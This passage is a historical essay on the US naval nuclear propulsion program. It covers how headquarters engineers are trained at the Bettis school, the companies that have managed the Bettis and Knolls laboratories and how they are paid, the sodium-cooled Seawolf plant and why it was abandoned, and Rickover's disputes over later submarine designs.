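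Rickover continued the teaching at the office. Senior engineers taught junior ones reactor theory, shielding and mathematics, professors from Washington universities lectured, and even secretaries had a course in the basic terms of nuclear engineering. From July 1949 he also had the typists send him a pink carbon copy of everything they typed, including unfinished drafts. He read these "pinks" at the end of each day and returned them with blunt comments on grammar, vague wording and reasoning. This taught young engineers to write precisely, and it let him stop a bad answer to a laboratory before it went out. According to Yang, when managers complained that they could not keep track of every draft, Rickover replied that it was up to them to know more about their own sections than he did.

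### The Bettis Reactor Engineering School

The main course for headquarters engineers is now the Bettis Reactor Engineering School, which the laboratory runs near Pittsburgh. Navy officers and civilian engineers from headquarters attend. The course lasts six months according to the U.S. Navy's *What to Expect*, or five according to a Naval Reactors official quoted by Maxfield (2024) in *Shipyard hosts Naval Reactors employees during two-week orientation program for new engineers*.

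According to Krahn, new engineers spend their first six to twelve months at headquarters, where senior staff teach an introductory course with homework and tests. They then take a course at Bettis that covers mathematics, nuclear physics, fluid mechanics, materials, statistics, radiation protection, control systems and the behavior of neutrons in a reactor core. The Bettis school has a small permanent staff, but working engineers from the laboratory do most of the teaching, to keep the material up to date.

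The course ends with a project in which students design a naval reactor. They start from a required level of performance and work through the mechanical design, the flow of heat and water, and the safety analysis. The design must meet Naval Reactors' normal safety requirements. Operators shut a reactor down by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The students must show that their reactor would shut down safely even if one rod stuck outside the core. Someone who has struggled to meet this requirement will better understand where a professional designer might have left little margin.

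The project is substantial enough to replace a master's thesis. Graduates can then earn an engineering degree by distance learning. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Naval Reactors-Mechanical/Electrical Engineering Program* gives as many credit hours for the project as for four Bettis courses combined (mathematics, structural mechanics, heat transfer and fluid flow, and reactor control and safety).

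The practical training is much shorter than the academic part. Krahn describes three weeks of shift work at a prototype and two weeks at a shipyard, both after the Bettis course. In 2012, the U.S. Navy's *Naval Reactors Engineer* described two weeks at a prototype before the course. Engineers now get nine weeks of instruction at headquarters, two weeks at a reactor training site, the Bettis course and then about three weeks at a shipyard. They then work for six months in a junior role under a supervisor while continuing their studies. The time at a reactor and shipyard lets engineers see the conditions under which other people will have to carry out their decisions, though it is too short to make them experienced operators or shipbuilders.

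Crews go through the separate schools described earlier, which combine theory with practice on a working reactor. Engineers from Bettis and Knolls largely trained the first crews, those of Nautilus and Seawolf, because nobody in the Navy could yet do it. As the nuclear fleet grew, the Navy's own schools took over most of the training. Krahn writes that student officers train on every watch station, including those of the enlisted sailors they will supervise. Headquarters still sets the examination for engineering officers, so a ship's captain cannot relax the standard to fill a vacancy.

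### Learning from the contractor

Awkwardly, the government engineers who are supposed to judge the laboratories' work independently learn much of their reactor engineering at a laboratory, from the contractor's employees. The official quoted by Maxfield says the prime contractor "facilitated" the Bettis course. Rickover was very strict about other kinds of closeness. According to Yang, he told one officer stationed with a contractor not to go to dinner with its people, and not even to let their dogs make friends. Several months of daily classes seem more likely to form attachments than an occasional dinner.

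In the early years the government did much of the teaching. Rickover's engineers gave training courses throughout the Bureau of Ships and taught scientists at Argonne, Oak Ridge, Westinghouse and General Electric about the problems of putting a reactor aboard a ship. Today the laboratory teaches the government's recruits, but the government still teaches some newly hired company engineers. Those in the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Nuclear Operations Program* spend six months at the Navy's Nuclear Power School and then nine months in hands-on training.

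There is a good reason for this arrangement. The laboratories employ most of the people who know how to design a naval reactor. A separate government school would need its own teachers, who would gradually fall behind unless they also designed reactors, which is the smart buyer problem again. The recruits also work at headquarters before going to Bettis and return to a headquarters supervisor afterward. The laboratory works only on naval propulsion, so its engineers have no rival product to promote to their students.

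These points address the worry about loyalty fairly well, but they do less to address shared mistakes. If the laboratory's method of calculating some stress is slightly wrong, and its engineers teach that method to the government's recruits, headquarters could check a design carefully and still get the same wrong answer. This is more likely because the office trains nearly all its own engineers, so few arrive with experience of doing things another way. The office's best protection is probably physical evidence. Tests on the prototype and the examination of spent cores in Idaho can show that a calculation was wrong even when the laboratory and headquarters both made the same mistake.

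Naval Reactors has also occasionally hired contractors' employees for specialties such as reactor physics. Duncan gives the example of Raab, who went to work for Westinghouse at Bettis in 1951 and moved to the Washington office in 1972. He must have known very well how the laboratory reached its answers and where it might go wrong. But he also had to judge the work of former colleagues, and possibly methods he had helped to develop.

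A former director of Naval Reactors recently joined the board of Fluor, the parent of the company that runs both laboratories. Admiral Frank Caldwell headed the office from 2015 until he retired in January 2024. He became a Fluor director in August 2026 and sits on the board's audit and governance committees. Fluor (2026) announced that his knowledge of nuclear operations and government affairs would support its growth in the nuclear, government and defense markets. Fluor did not mention in the announcement that its subsidiary runs the laboratories he used to supervise. Caldwell is also president of Orion Nuclear Energy and a director of the power company Entergy, so Fluor was not the only company that wanted his experience.

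The appointment came more than two and a half years after he left office, and it is not evidence that he favored Fluor while he was there. But it complicates the job of later directors, who must reject the work of Fluor's engineers when it falls short, knowing that the company has given one of their predecessors a seat on its board.

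## Choosing and paying the companies that run the laboratories

General Electric became the first management contractor in 1946, and Fluor, whose board Caldwell joined, is the latest. Bettis and Knolls had different contractors for about 60 years but have shared a contractor since February 2009.

| Laboratory | Company | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Knolls | General Electric | 1946 to 1993 |
| Knolls | Martin Marietta, later Lockheed Martin | 1993 to January 2009 |
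| Bettis | Westinghouse | 1948–49 to the late 1990s |
| Bettis | Bechtel | Late 1990s to January 2009 |
| Both | Bechtel | February 2009 to September 2018 |
| Both | Fluor | Since October 2018 |

The two founding companies seem to have left for reasons of corporate strategy. General Electric sold its aerospace business, including Knolls, to Martin Marietta in 1993, and Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed two years later. Westinghouse bought the CBS broadcasting network in 1995, renamed itself CBS and sold its industrial businesses. Bechtel took over at Bettis.

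The government made the later changes itself. In 2008 it put both laboratories under a single contract, which Bechtel won. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2008) made Bechtel's chance of a five-year extension depend partly on achieving the savings expected from shared services, so cost was evidently one reason for combining them. Fluor won the next contract in 2018.

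Bettis has two founding dates because Westinghouse had a preliminary contract for the work before it had a site. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Westinghouse signed that contract on December 10, 1948. Six days later it asked the Commission to approve a site, Pittsburgh's former main airport, which had 160 mostly flat acres and two hangars. The Commission agreed in January 1949, and they signed the full contract that July. Westinghouse acquired the land with an option for the government to buy it later, so the government did not own Bettis at first. Naval Sea Systems Command's *Naval Reactors awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion, LLC* (2018) gives 1946 for all the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's sites, but that date fits only Knolls, which did not yet have a naval reactor project.

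### Why Westinghouse agreed and General Electric held out

Westinghouse had no reactor business in 1948 and badly wanted one. Its president, Gwilym Price, feared that General Electric already had the lead. He set up a separate atomic power division that worked only on the submarine reactor, and put 34-year-old Charles Weaver in charge. Weaver had more experience in sales than in engineering, but he had worked with Rickover during the war. Price let him take top people from the rest of the company, over the objections of some of their managers. When Rickover's staff came to Pittsburgh to lecture on atomic energy, Price attended, and many of his senior executives followed.

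Rickover still had many complaints, and in September 1949 he went over Weaver's head to a senior vice president. He said Weaver was asking for about twice as much money for research as for engineering and had no real schedule or technical director. Many of Weaver's people were also reluctant to attend meetings in the evenings and on weekends. Weaver appointed a technical director that month, with Rickover's approval.

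General Electric could be more difficult because it ran the Hanford plant in Washington State, which made plutonium for the country's nuclear weapons, and the Commission could not risk upsetting it. The company also had its own reactor to promote, the power-breeder, a civilian design cooled by liquid metal and meant to generate electricity while producing more fuel than it used.

In September 1948 General Electric offered to build a submarine reactor based on the same technology as its power-breeder. Rickover suspected that the company knew the power-breeder would not breed well and wanted the Navy to rescue its investment. He warned Admiral Mills that the Navy might be buying into a "white elephant". Uranium was also very scarce, and the amount needed for one or two of General Electric's reactors might have powered as many as six of the type Rickover preferred.

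The argument went on for another 18 months. In April 1949, a group at Knolls estimated that a submarine reactor would take almost ten years and cost $54 million. Rickover thought this preposterous compared with the schedule Westinghouse was drafting. In August, Commission officials, including Rickover, complained that no single senior person at General Electric was responsible for its atomic work. The company's head of research replied that an organization should be judged by its results, and that Knolls was the best laboratory the Commission had.

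General Electric agreed to shift staff to the submarine project in the spring of 1950, after the power-breeder project had failed. A feasibility report that February in effect conceded that the original idea no longer worked, and in March the Commission declined to authorize construction. In April the company offered to move about half the technical staff at Knolls to the submarine project and keep the other half, about 100 people, on work for Hanford. Rickover had lobbied hard for this, but the collapse of the rival project probably mattered more. When he later asked for more of General Electric's people, the new manager of Knolls pointed out that the submarine work earned no profit and that the company needed one.

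Rickover put up with all this because he wanted a second contractor. If Westinghouse had been the only one and had failed, the Navy might have had to accept General Electric's terms. The single contract of 2009 removed this protection. Bettis still leads plant design for the Ford-class carriers and Knolls for the Virginia-class and Columbia-class submarines, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*. But both laboratories now report to the same company, so headquarters can no longer ask a rival contractor to check or take over a struggling project. It has to rely more on its own engineers and on the threat of replacing the company.

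### A vague contract and a small fee

The Westinghouse contract of July 1949 was deliberately vague about the work. Nobody could yet list the tasks needed to build a submarine reactor, so James Ramey, a lawyer for the Commission, gave up trying and had the two sides promise to act "in a spirit of partnership and friendly cooperation". Such terms would have left a customer who did not understand reactors at the company's mercy. Rickover welcomed them because he thought a contract's value depended entirely on how the customer enforced it, and the loose wording left him free to give technical direction from day to day.

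The government paid the company on a cost-plus-fixed-fee basis. It repaid allowable costs and added a fee, which the two sides set in advance from an estimate of the year's costs. The fee was 5 percent of the first $5 million, 4 percent of the next $5 million and 3 percent of the next $10 million. For the 1950 fiscal year, the estimate of $2,431,430 gave a fee of $121,570. The fee stayed the same even if actual costs differed from the estimate. A fee that rose with actual spending would have been illegal because the company would have earned more by wasting money.

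The laboratories still work on this basis, but the fee has become a much smaller share of the cost. The amended version of Bechtel's contract, also titled the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2008), lists the fee and estimated cost for each year from 2009 to 2016. The fees total $57.6 million, or 0.8 percent of the estimated costs of about $7.2 billion. Between 2010 and 2013, the estimated yearly cost rose by 35 percent and the fee by only 6 percent. These figures exclude Bechtel's separate contract with the Navy.

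A fixed fee removes the reward for overspending within a year, but it does not reward thrift. A company that finishes the work for less than the estimate keeps none of the savings, and one that overspends still gets its costs back if the government accepts them. The government therefore has to control costs itself. Under Bechtel's contract, headquarters could cap the number of laboratory staff and had to approve budgets for items as small as travel and overtime.

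### What changes with the contractor

When a new company takes over, most of the staff stay, along with the government-owned site and equipment. Bechtel had to offer jobs to the existing employees and take over the existing subcontracts. In 2018, Fluor had less than three months to prepare, from July 12 to the end of September. That is far too little time to learn to design naval reactors, but Fluor had to replace only the management.

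The government also keeps control of the work. It set Bechtel's objectives in more than a dozen technical areas, from reactor physics to valves. Bechtel had to turn them into a detailed seven-year plan, get the government's approval and update the plan every year. The company could use its own judgment only where the government had given no instructions. The manager of Naval Reactors' field office near Pittsburgh signed and administered the contract. Only the designated contracting officers, not inspectors, could waive a requirement or accept work that did not meet one.

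The new company brings its own senior managers, bids its own fee, and takes on some of the risk. Fluor set up a subsidiary, Fluor Marine Propulsion, for this job. A subsidiary with few assets of its own would have little to lose, so Fluor had to guarantee its performance and name one executive with sole responsibility for it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* for the Fluor contract names Tom D'Agostino, who had previously run Naval Reactors' parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration.

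The contractor is the legal employer, which can be expensive. In the mid-1990s the government ordered Knolls, then run by Lockheed Martin, to cut a set number of jobs. The company chose 31 people to dismiss, and 28 of them sued it for age discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that an employer in this position must prove it relied on reasonable factors other than age.

The public bears most of the risk of a reactor accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the Energy Department covers its contractors against public claims from a nuclear accident, up to a legal limit. Without this coverage, few companies would accept the risk for a fee of less than 1 percent.

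Bechtel's fee was also partly protected. Energy Department contractors can normally lose some of their fee for serious worker-safety failures, but Congress had exempted the naval sites from the department's worker-safety regulations, so Bechtel's contract dropped this penalty. It kept the penalties for security and environmental failures. Naval Reactors therefore relied on giving orders and on the possibility of not renewing the contract, and had little need for financial penalties.

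### The Fluor contract

Naval Reactors chose Fluor in what Naval Sea Systems Command called a full and open competition. The ten-year contract drew only two offers, according to *Fluor Wins Potential $13B US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Support Contract* (Crews, 2018), but Fluor still replaced the incumbent.

The announced value of about $30 billion over ten years combines two contracts. The Energy Department's share was $17 billion, with $8.5 billion for the five years to September 2023 and $8.5 billion for an optional five more. The Navy's share was up to $13.07 billion. The government took up the option, and Defense and Munitions' *Naval Nuclear Laboratory* reported the extension through 2028. The ceiling on the Energy Department's share has since risen to $18.5 billion, according to the contract database HigherGov.

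Nearly all this money pays for salaries, materials and operations. Fluor itself earns a fee, and it seems to have bid low. Each bidder proposed a "fee discount factor" to apply to the fee set by the department's formula. Bechtel's was 82.5 percent and Fluor's was 50 percent. The factor is probably the share of the fee that the company keeps, which would mean Fluor offered to work for half the standard amount. If it were the share given up, Bechtel's bid would imply a standard fee of almost 5 percent on a budget near $1 billion, which is hard to believe. If the formula is unchanged, Fluor's fee would be around half a percent of cost.

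The Navy keeps adding to its part of the contract. The latest modification is worth $2.41 billion. The Navy awarded it on September 24, 2026, and the Pentagon announced it on October 23, according to Defense Daily's *Fluor Marine Propulsion Wins $2.4 Billion Naval Nuclear Propulsion Contract Mod*. The Vanguard USA, relying on other outlets' reports of the Pentagon notice, describes that figure as a ceiling and says $597,900 was committed at the time of the award. The Navy will fund the rest as work goes ahead. The modification probably covers the Navy's work for fiscal 2027, since it came a week before that fiscal year began, as similar ones have. The notice reportedly did not specify the scope.

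The present management period reportedly ends on September 30, 2028, and Naval Reactors has not decided what comes next. It could hold another competition and change the company again without moving the laboratories. It has less choice with its component supplier. Defense Daily's *Contract Award* describes a $928 million addition to Bechtel Plant Machinery's contract, which the Navy awarded without competition because it considered Bechtel the only responsible source. Bechtel no longer runs the laboratories but has kept the component work, where the company's experience is harder to hand over.

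### Shippingport

Price reorganized his company for reasons other than the 1950 fee of $121,570. Hewlett and Duncan write that Westinghouse wanted, among other things, to be ready for a future market in civilian power reactors. The naval program helped create that market with the Shippingport power station.

The Shippingport power station grew out of a reactor that Westinghouse was developing for an aircraft carrier. The Eisenhower administration canceled that reactor in 1953, and the Commission turned the work into a civilian project under Rickover. The government paid for most of the Shippingport reactor and owned it. Duquesne Light, the local utility, provided the site, built the part of the plant that made electricity, put $5 million toward the reactor and agreed to buy its steam. Duquesne's employees ran the station, though Rickover kept representatives there.

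Naval cores use highly enriched uranium, which contains a far higher proportion of the easily split isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. This fuel makes a core small and long-lasting but much too expensive for an electric company, so the engineers could not use a submarine reactor unchanged on land. At Shippingport, Bettis surrounded a small "seed" of highly enriched fuel with a large "blanket" of natural uranium. The blanket supplied about half the power. Bettis made it from pellets of uranium oxide in zirconium alloy tubes, because oxide withstands hot water much better than uranium metal does. Nearly all water-cooled power reactors now use oxide fuel in such tubes.

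The station reached full power in December 1957 and ran until 1982. Its last core, made from thorium and a type of uranium bred from thorium, produced slightly more fuel than it consumed.

Shippingport was a commercial failure by ordinary standards. Its early electricity cost roughly ten times as much as electricity from coal, so a utility could not have concluded from it that nuclear power would be profitable. But Rickover and the Commission had built it to show that a large reactor could supply a city reliably and to give industry real figures, and it did both.

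### What the companies gained

Naval Reactors and its contractors published much of what they had learned. *The Metallurgy of Zirconium* (1955), the *Reactor Shielding Design Manual* (1956) and the *Corrosion and Wear Handbook for Water-Cooled Reactors* (1957) gave civilian designers data that had taken the government years of testing to obtain. *The Shippingport Pressurized Water Reactor* (1958), written by engineers at Bettis and Duquesne Light, described the whole station. Much of this was also available to Westinghouse's competitors.

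Westinghouse's engineers had done the work themselves, which gave the company an advantage its competitors could not get from a handbook. John Simpson, who managed Bettis in the late 1950s, later ran the company's power business. Westinghouse supplied the pressurized-water reactor for the Yankee Rowe station in Massachusetts, which started up in 1960, and licensed its designs abroad, including to the French company Framatome. Most of France's current reactors derive from the designs licensed to Framatome.

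Suppliers also gained, because companies that had learned to make pumps, valves, steam generators and zirconium parts to Rickover's standards could sell similar equipment to utilities. Combustion Engineering, which built a naval prototype in Connecticut, and Babcock & Wilcox, which made naval components, both later sold pressurized-water power reactors. The Navy's schools also gave utilities a steady supply of trained operators as sailors left the service.

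General Electric sold boiling-water reactors instead. In this design, water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine, so the plant needs no steam generators. The design suits submarines poorly because the steam carries some radioactivity into the turbine and the ship's movement could disturb the boiling. Argonne's engineers ran the main early experiments in Idaho from 1953 and showed that a reactor could remain stable with water boiling in its core. General Electric then built a small plant at Vallecitos in California and a large one at Dresden, near Chicago, which opened in 1960. The company benefited from naval work on zirconium, oxide fuel and water chemistry, but its own naval project at Knolls had begun with liquid-metal cooling, so unlike Westinghouse it had no shipboard design to adapt.

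### Did the Navy lock in the wrong reactor?

Some economists think the Navy's choice of reactor may have left the world with worse nuclear power plants. Robin Cowan made the best-known version of this argument in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). Light-water reactors use ordinary water and include both the pressurized and the boiling types. Cowan argues that they may be inferior to designs cooled by gas or by heavy water, which absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water.

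His explanation is that each reactor of a given type makes the next one cheaper and less risky, because designers, suppliers and regulators gain experience. A type that starts early can therefore stay ahead of one that would have been better with the same experience. The Navy paid for the early development of light water because it needed a compact plant for submarines, and Shippingport carried the technology into civilian use. The American government then promoted it in Europe. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete plants at fixed prices, often at a loss, and utilities ordered many more. By the time other designs were ready, light water was too far ahead for them to catch up.

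The first half of this argument is persuasive. A submarine needs a small, rugged plant and can use very expensive fuel, while a power station has plenty of room and has to compete on price. The same basic design is very unlikely to be the best for both.

It is harder to show that the world lost a better reactor. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, economists who criticize lock-in arguments, argue that such a loss matters for policy only if somebody could have known of a better option at the time and chosen it. The history of the rival reactors makes that hard to show. Britain stayed with gas cooling, but its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, produced no power until 1983, and the country later built a pressurized-water reactor instead. France gave up its own gas-cooled line at the end of the 1960s. In the United States, a sodium-cooled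 reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966, and the gas-cooled Fort St. Vrain station in Colorado closed in 1989 after years of trouble.

Cowan's defenders can fairly reply that these designs never had the Navy's money to get them through their early failures. Canada's heavy-water reactors have worked well enough to sell abroad. They show that light water was not the only practical choice, but also that a determined country could avoid being locked into it.

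The United States had another reason to prefer light-water reactors. They need enriched uranium, and the country already had enormous enrichment plants, built to make weapons. Britain and Canada began with natural uranium, which works with graphite or heavy water but not with ordinary water. General Electric's success also suggests that light water had attractions apart from its naval use. The company's boiling-water reactors make up about a third of those operating in the United States, although no American warship has ever used one.

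## Choosing a reactor type and abandoning another

In 1948 engineers thought that pressurized water, a gas, or a liquid metal such as sodium might carry heat out of a naval reactor. Rickover gave up gas early and had companies build full-scale plants of the other two types. By 1957 the Navy had a submarine powered by each.

### Two projects in parallel

The Atomic Energy Commission would have preferred to choose a reactor type from studies. Walter Zinn, the physicist who directed Argonne, planned to have a separate group study each type and then develop the most promising one. Hewlett and Duncan write that Mills and Rickover did not believe studies could identify the best type. A reactor can be sound in theory but impossible to keep running, and they thought engineers would discover this only by building one. They also wanted a second type in reserve in case the first failed.

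The Navy never built a gas-cooled plant. The main gas-cooled design available was the Daniels pile, a power reactor that engineers at Oak Ridge were working on. In the fall of 1947 Rickover told them that technical difficulties would doom it, and persuaded their leader, Harold Etherington, to study pressurized water instead. Rickover still had one officer following gas cooling in 1949. Hewlett and Duncan write that he had dropped gas cooling as an immediate goal by the summer of 1950, while Bovey, in *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959*, gives the date as 1949.

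Size was probably the main obstacle to a gas-cooled submarine reactor. A gas carries much less heat than the same volume of water or liquid metal, so the plant needs large passages and powerful blowers, and a submarine has little room for either. Rickover didn't object to gas cooling in general. When a congressman asked him in 1957 which civilian reactor he would most like to work on, he answered "Gas cooled".

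### Water against sodium

Sodium had several advantages over water as a coolant. A water-cooled plant runs at high pressure, so it needs a thick steel vessel around the core, and pipes and pumps that can hold that pressure for years without leaking. Sodium stays liquid up to about 1,600 degrees Fahrenheit at atmospheric pressure. It also conducts heat very well and can leave the core much hotter than water can. This makes hotter steam, which lets a turbine do more work. Because sodium conducts electricity, a magnetic field can push it through the pipes, so the pump needs no moving parts and can be completely sealed.

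But the core was harder to design. Water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Sodium hardly slows them, so General Electric's engineers had to add beryllium, a toxic metal that is difficult to shape. Their reactor still needed more uranium than a water-cooled one.

Sodium also reacts violently with water, and only a metal wall separates the two in the steam generator, so a small crack can be disastrous. In a water-cooled plant, a similar crack lets slightly radioactive water into the steam, which is a nuisance but does not start a chemical reaction. The engineers at Knolls built their steam generators with double-walled tubes and put mercury between the walls, so they could tell that one wall had failed if mercury turned up in the sodium or the steam.

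Neutrons turn some of the sodium into sodium-24, which gives off very penetrating radiation and has a half-life of about 15 hours. After the reactor shuts down, this radioactivity takes about six days to fall to a thousandth of its original level. Every pipe and component that carried sodium therefore needed shielding, and the crew had to wait much longer before making repairs than in a pressurized-water plant, where the strongest radioactivity in the water fades within minutes.

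Sodium also freezes at about 208 degrees Fahrenheit, so heaters have to keep the pipes hot whenever the reactor is off. A crew with a leak at sea would have to wait for the radiation to die down before repairing it, while keeping the rest of the sodium molten and away from moisture. A utility could buy electricity from its neighbors during the repair, but a submarine might be without its main engine in enemy waters.

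### Seawolf

General Electric built the land prototype of the sodium-cooled plant at West Milton, New York, now the Kesselring site. The prototype was ready to run in the spring of 1955, two years after the water-cooled one in Idaho. In June it ran at full power for the equivalent of a voyage of more than 2,000 miles. A few weeks later, a small generator attached to it supplied the first nuclear electricity sold commercially in the United States.

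The leaks began almost at once:

- In July 1955, traces of mercury in the sodium revealed a leak in a steam generator. By the end of the summer each of the superheaters, which heat the steam further before it reaches the turbines, had leaked too.
- In January 1956 the prototype ran on both of its steam circuits for the first time in six months, after Knolls had plugged the steam generator leaks.
- On August 19, 1956, the plant aboard the submarine Seawolf failed during its first full-power run, at the shipyard. The liquid between the tube walls, by then an alloy of sodium and potassium, had leaked and made corrosion worse. The engineers found two cracks in the steam piping and a leak in a superheater.

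Seawolf had the same weaknesses as the prototype because the two schedules overlapped. When the prototype leaked, the shipyard had already launched the submarine and started installing its machinery, leaving no time to substitute better equipment. The engineers bypassed the superheaters, so Seawolf made its first sea trials in February 1957 at reduced power.

Rickover had already decided to abandon sodium. Early in November 1956 he told the Commission that he would replace Seawolf's reactor with a water-cooled one like the one in Nautilus. He described sodium plants as costly, complicated, hard to repair and "susceptible to prolonged shut down as a result of even minor malfunctions". Hewlett and Duncan add that if the water-cooled plant in Nautilus had failed, he would have had to solve the steam generator problem instead of abandoning sodium.

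Seawolf served for almost two years with its original plant. In 1958 it stayed submerged for 60 days, far longer than any submarine before it, so the plant was usable. At the end of that year it went back to the Electric Boat shipyard for the new reactor, which used spare parts from the Nautilus project. It rejoined the fleet in 1960.

This is good evidence that Rickover would fund an alternative to water-cooled reactors and then drop it for reasons that others could check. He ended the project after more than six years, even though a finished submarine depended on it and a powerful company had a stake in it, circumstances in which many government programs continue.

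The comparison was not entirely fair to sodium, though. Rickover thought Knolls was much worse at engineering than Bettis, and the leaks were in the steam equipment rather than the reactor core. A better laboratory might have built a plant that did not leak, but the coolant would still have been one that froze, burned in water and kept the crew out of the reactor compartment for days, so Rickover was probably right to reject sodium for submarines. The Seawolf trial could not show whether gas cooling, or another type the Navy never built, would have been better than water.

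The decision also narrowed the competition, because once Knolls had switched to water-cooled reactors, Rickover could still compare two contractors but no longer two types of reactor.

### The charge of conservatism

Critics soon argued that the office had become too attached to its success. In July 1962 a National Academy of Sciences panel sent Admiral George Anderson, the Navy's top officer, a report calling for lighter propulsion plants. As Duncan relates, the panel praised Naval Reactors' unmatched experience and admitted that the office's judgment had often proved better than other experts'. But it warned that the pioneers of a successful technology are "not usually the group best qualified to take the next major step forward". Other critics compared the pressurized-water reactor to the aircraft engines that preceded the jet.

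General Electric had already tried to get around the office. In 1955 it proposed working with a shipyard and a firm of naval architects to study reactors for surface ships. It later offered to pay a quarter of the cost if it could choose the staff and direct the work. Rickover objected, but the head of the Bureau of Ships approved a contract. In July 1957 the three companies recommended a gas-cooled reactor as the best hope of a plant light enough for a large destroyer. Rickover's engineers disputed the claim that it would save much weight, and by late 1958 they had defeated the proposal.

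Hewlett and Duncan think Rickover was probably right about the engineering, but that senior officers reasonably worried about letting one group decide which ideas the Navy would pursue, especially when its head was so hostile to outside proposals. General Electric was not neutral either, since it wanted to sell reactors and resented Rickover's control of Knolls.

Naval Reactors studied alternatives. In 1956 Knolls looked at an organic coolant, an oil-like liquid, and in 1957 Bettis looked at a gas-cooled reactor driving a gas turbine. According to Duncan, the organic coolant's expected advantages disappeared on closer study and experiment, while the gas plant saved no weight and might have been more hazardous. Bettis also found serious drawbacks in a boiling-water reactor. These studies are weaker evidence than Seawolf because nobody built the plants, and the laboratories that rejected them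 worked for Rickover, whose judgment was in question.

The Soviet navy's seven Alfa-class submarines used a different liquid-metal coolant, a mixture of lead and bismuth that does not react violently with water. They were small and could exceed 40 knots, so critics were right that another reactor type could produce a remarkable submarine. But the coolant solidified if it got too cold, and crews often had to keep the reactor running in port to prevent this. An earlier Soviet submarine with the same coolant, K-27, had a reactor accident in 1968 that killed nine men. Rickover would not have accepted these problems in exchange for the speed.

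### Rickover's reply

A 1961 document in the office's files sets out Rickover's case. Safety came first and reliability close behind, because a warship that loses power in battle may not survive. The Navy had set off explosives near nuclear ships under way to test how well their plants withstood shock. Rickover wanted spare capacity in the machinery, equipment the crew could repair, and a separate means of propulsion for emergencies. He opposed automatic controls in systems vital to safety, since a control could fail without anyone noticing. All this added weight, which critics could easily measure. The benefit, largely fewer breakdowns, was harder to see.

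He could also point out that water-cooled plants were still improving. The first core of Nautilus lasted 62,000 miles and cost $4 million. The second lasted 90,000 miles, and the third lasted 140,000 and cost about $3 million, so the core cost per mile fell by about two-thirds. A new type of reactor might be ready in ten years, and it would have to beat the water-cooled plants available by then.

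Experience also made design work much faster. In September 1955 the Navy asked Bettis for a plant to power faster submarines, and within about two months headquarters and the laboratory had fixed the main features of the reactor, called S5W. They were confident enough to do without a land prototype. According to NR-HA, a historical association for the program, the S5W powered 58 attack submarines and 41 missile submarines.

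Water-cooled reactors proved to be a good choice for submarines, but the record does not establish that they were the best, because they got nearly all the money and experience after 1956, much as they later did in civilian power.

Rickover took more risks with water-cooled plants than his reputation suggests. In the late 1950s he proposed using natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooler, denser water sinks. This flow would let the reactor run without its large pumps for much of the time. Fewer pumps meant fewer parts that could break and less noise for an enemy to hear. The Commission hesitated because nobody knew whether the flow would stay steady in a rolling ship. Rickover retorted that people had criticized him for not developing new reactors and were now holding him up when he tried. He had a prototype built in Idaho that imitated a ship's motion, and the submarine Narwhal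 entered service with the new plant in 1969. The Navy built no other submarines of that class, but it used the advances in later ones.

### Glenard P. Lipscomb

In the dispute over the submarine Glenard P. Lipscomb, Rickover favored a novel design, electric drive, and defense officials were more cautious. A steam turbine works best at high speed and a propeller at low speed, so submarines normally connect them with reduction gears, which are noisy. In an electric-drive submarine, the turbine runs a generator that powers a motor, which turns the propeller. This is quieter but takes up more space and weighs more, so the submarine is slower.

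The small submarine Tullibee had used electric drive successfully since 1960, and in 1964 Rickover asked for a study of a faster version. By early 1966 the new ship clearly would not be fast. Paul Nitze, the Secretary of the Navy, asked why the Navy wanted a submarine slower than the ones it was already building. Other opponents said that if Rickover wanted to test electric drive, he should use an experimental ship. Rickover answered that only a working warship could show whether electric drive was any good.

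General Electric did not want to make the machinery. It expected the Navy to build only one such ship, saw no commercial use for the equipment, and complained that Naval Reactors tended to tighten its specifications after work had begun. The company signed a preliminary contract in August 1967 after long negotiations. The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, still doubted that the ship was worth its rising cost, and the Navy offered to give up a destroyer escort to help pay for it. Under heavy pressure from Congress, the Secretary of Defense approved the ship in October 1968.

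The ship entered service in December 1974, and General Electric was right that there would be no second one. Duncan says the ship contributed greatly to propulsion technology, but the information needed to judge this is secret. Rickover was evidently willing to back an unusual design, and he had enough support in Congress to get it built when defense officials doubted that it was worth the money.

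### The Los Angeles class

The argument over the Los Angeles class of attack submarines was about who should set the direction of a new ship. From the mid-1960s Rickover wanted a fast submarine that could escort aircraft carriers, and he began with a more powerful propulsion plant. Defense officials wanted to study the enemy threat and all the main technologies together before settling on a ship, a process they called concept formulation. An assistant to Foster wrote in December 1967 that Rickover's submarine would mean spending money "for the wrong boat, at the wrong time, for the wrong reasons". He thought a smaller, quieter, faster and much cheaper submarine was possible within a few years.

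The officials' proposed ship had two natural-circulation reactors, lighter gears, a smaller crew and two propellers turning in opposite directions. Rickover called their hopes for it "wishful thinking". His doubt was reasonable, because the design needed several unproven ideas to work at the same time. Narwhal had not yet gone to sea with even one natural-circulation reactor, and an earlier attempt at paired propellers had failed.

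In early January 1968 Rickover learned that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had rejected the fast submarine. Two days later a Soviet submarine of an old class kept up with the carrier Enterprise at a speed that shocked American intelligence. Rickover took this to Congress, where the committees trusted him far more than they trusted McNamara's staff. A panel of experienced submarine officers also backed his design, accepting a shallower diving depth than the previous class had in order to save weight and gain speed. In June Foster spent two days aboard a submarine and approved a whole new class.

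Rickover won this dispute without any test like the one that had ruled out sodium. In 1967 he had urged the Navy to try promising ideas in single ships before building many, and by that rule the rival design arguably deserved a trial ship. But one would have been expensive, and the Navy believed it needed faster submarines soon.

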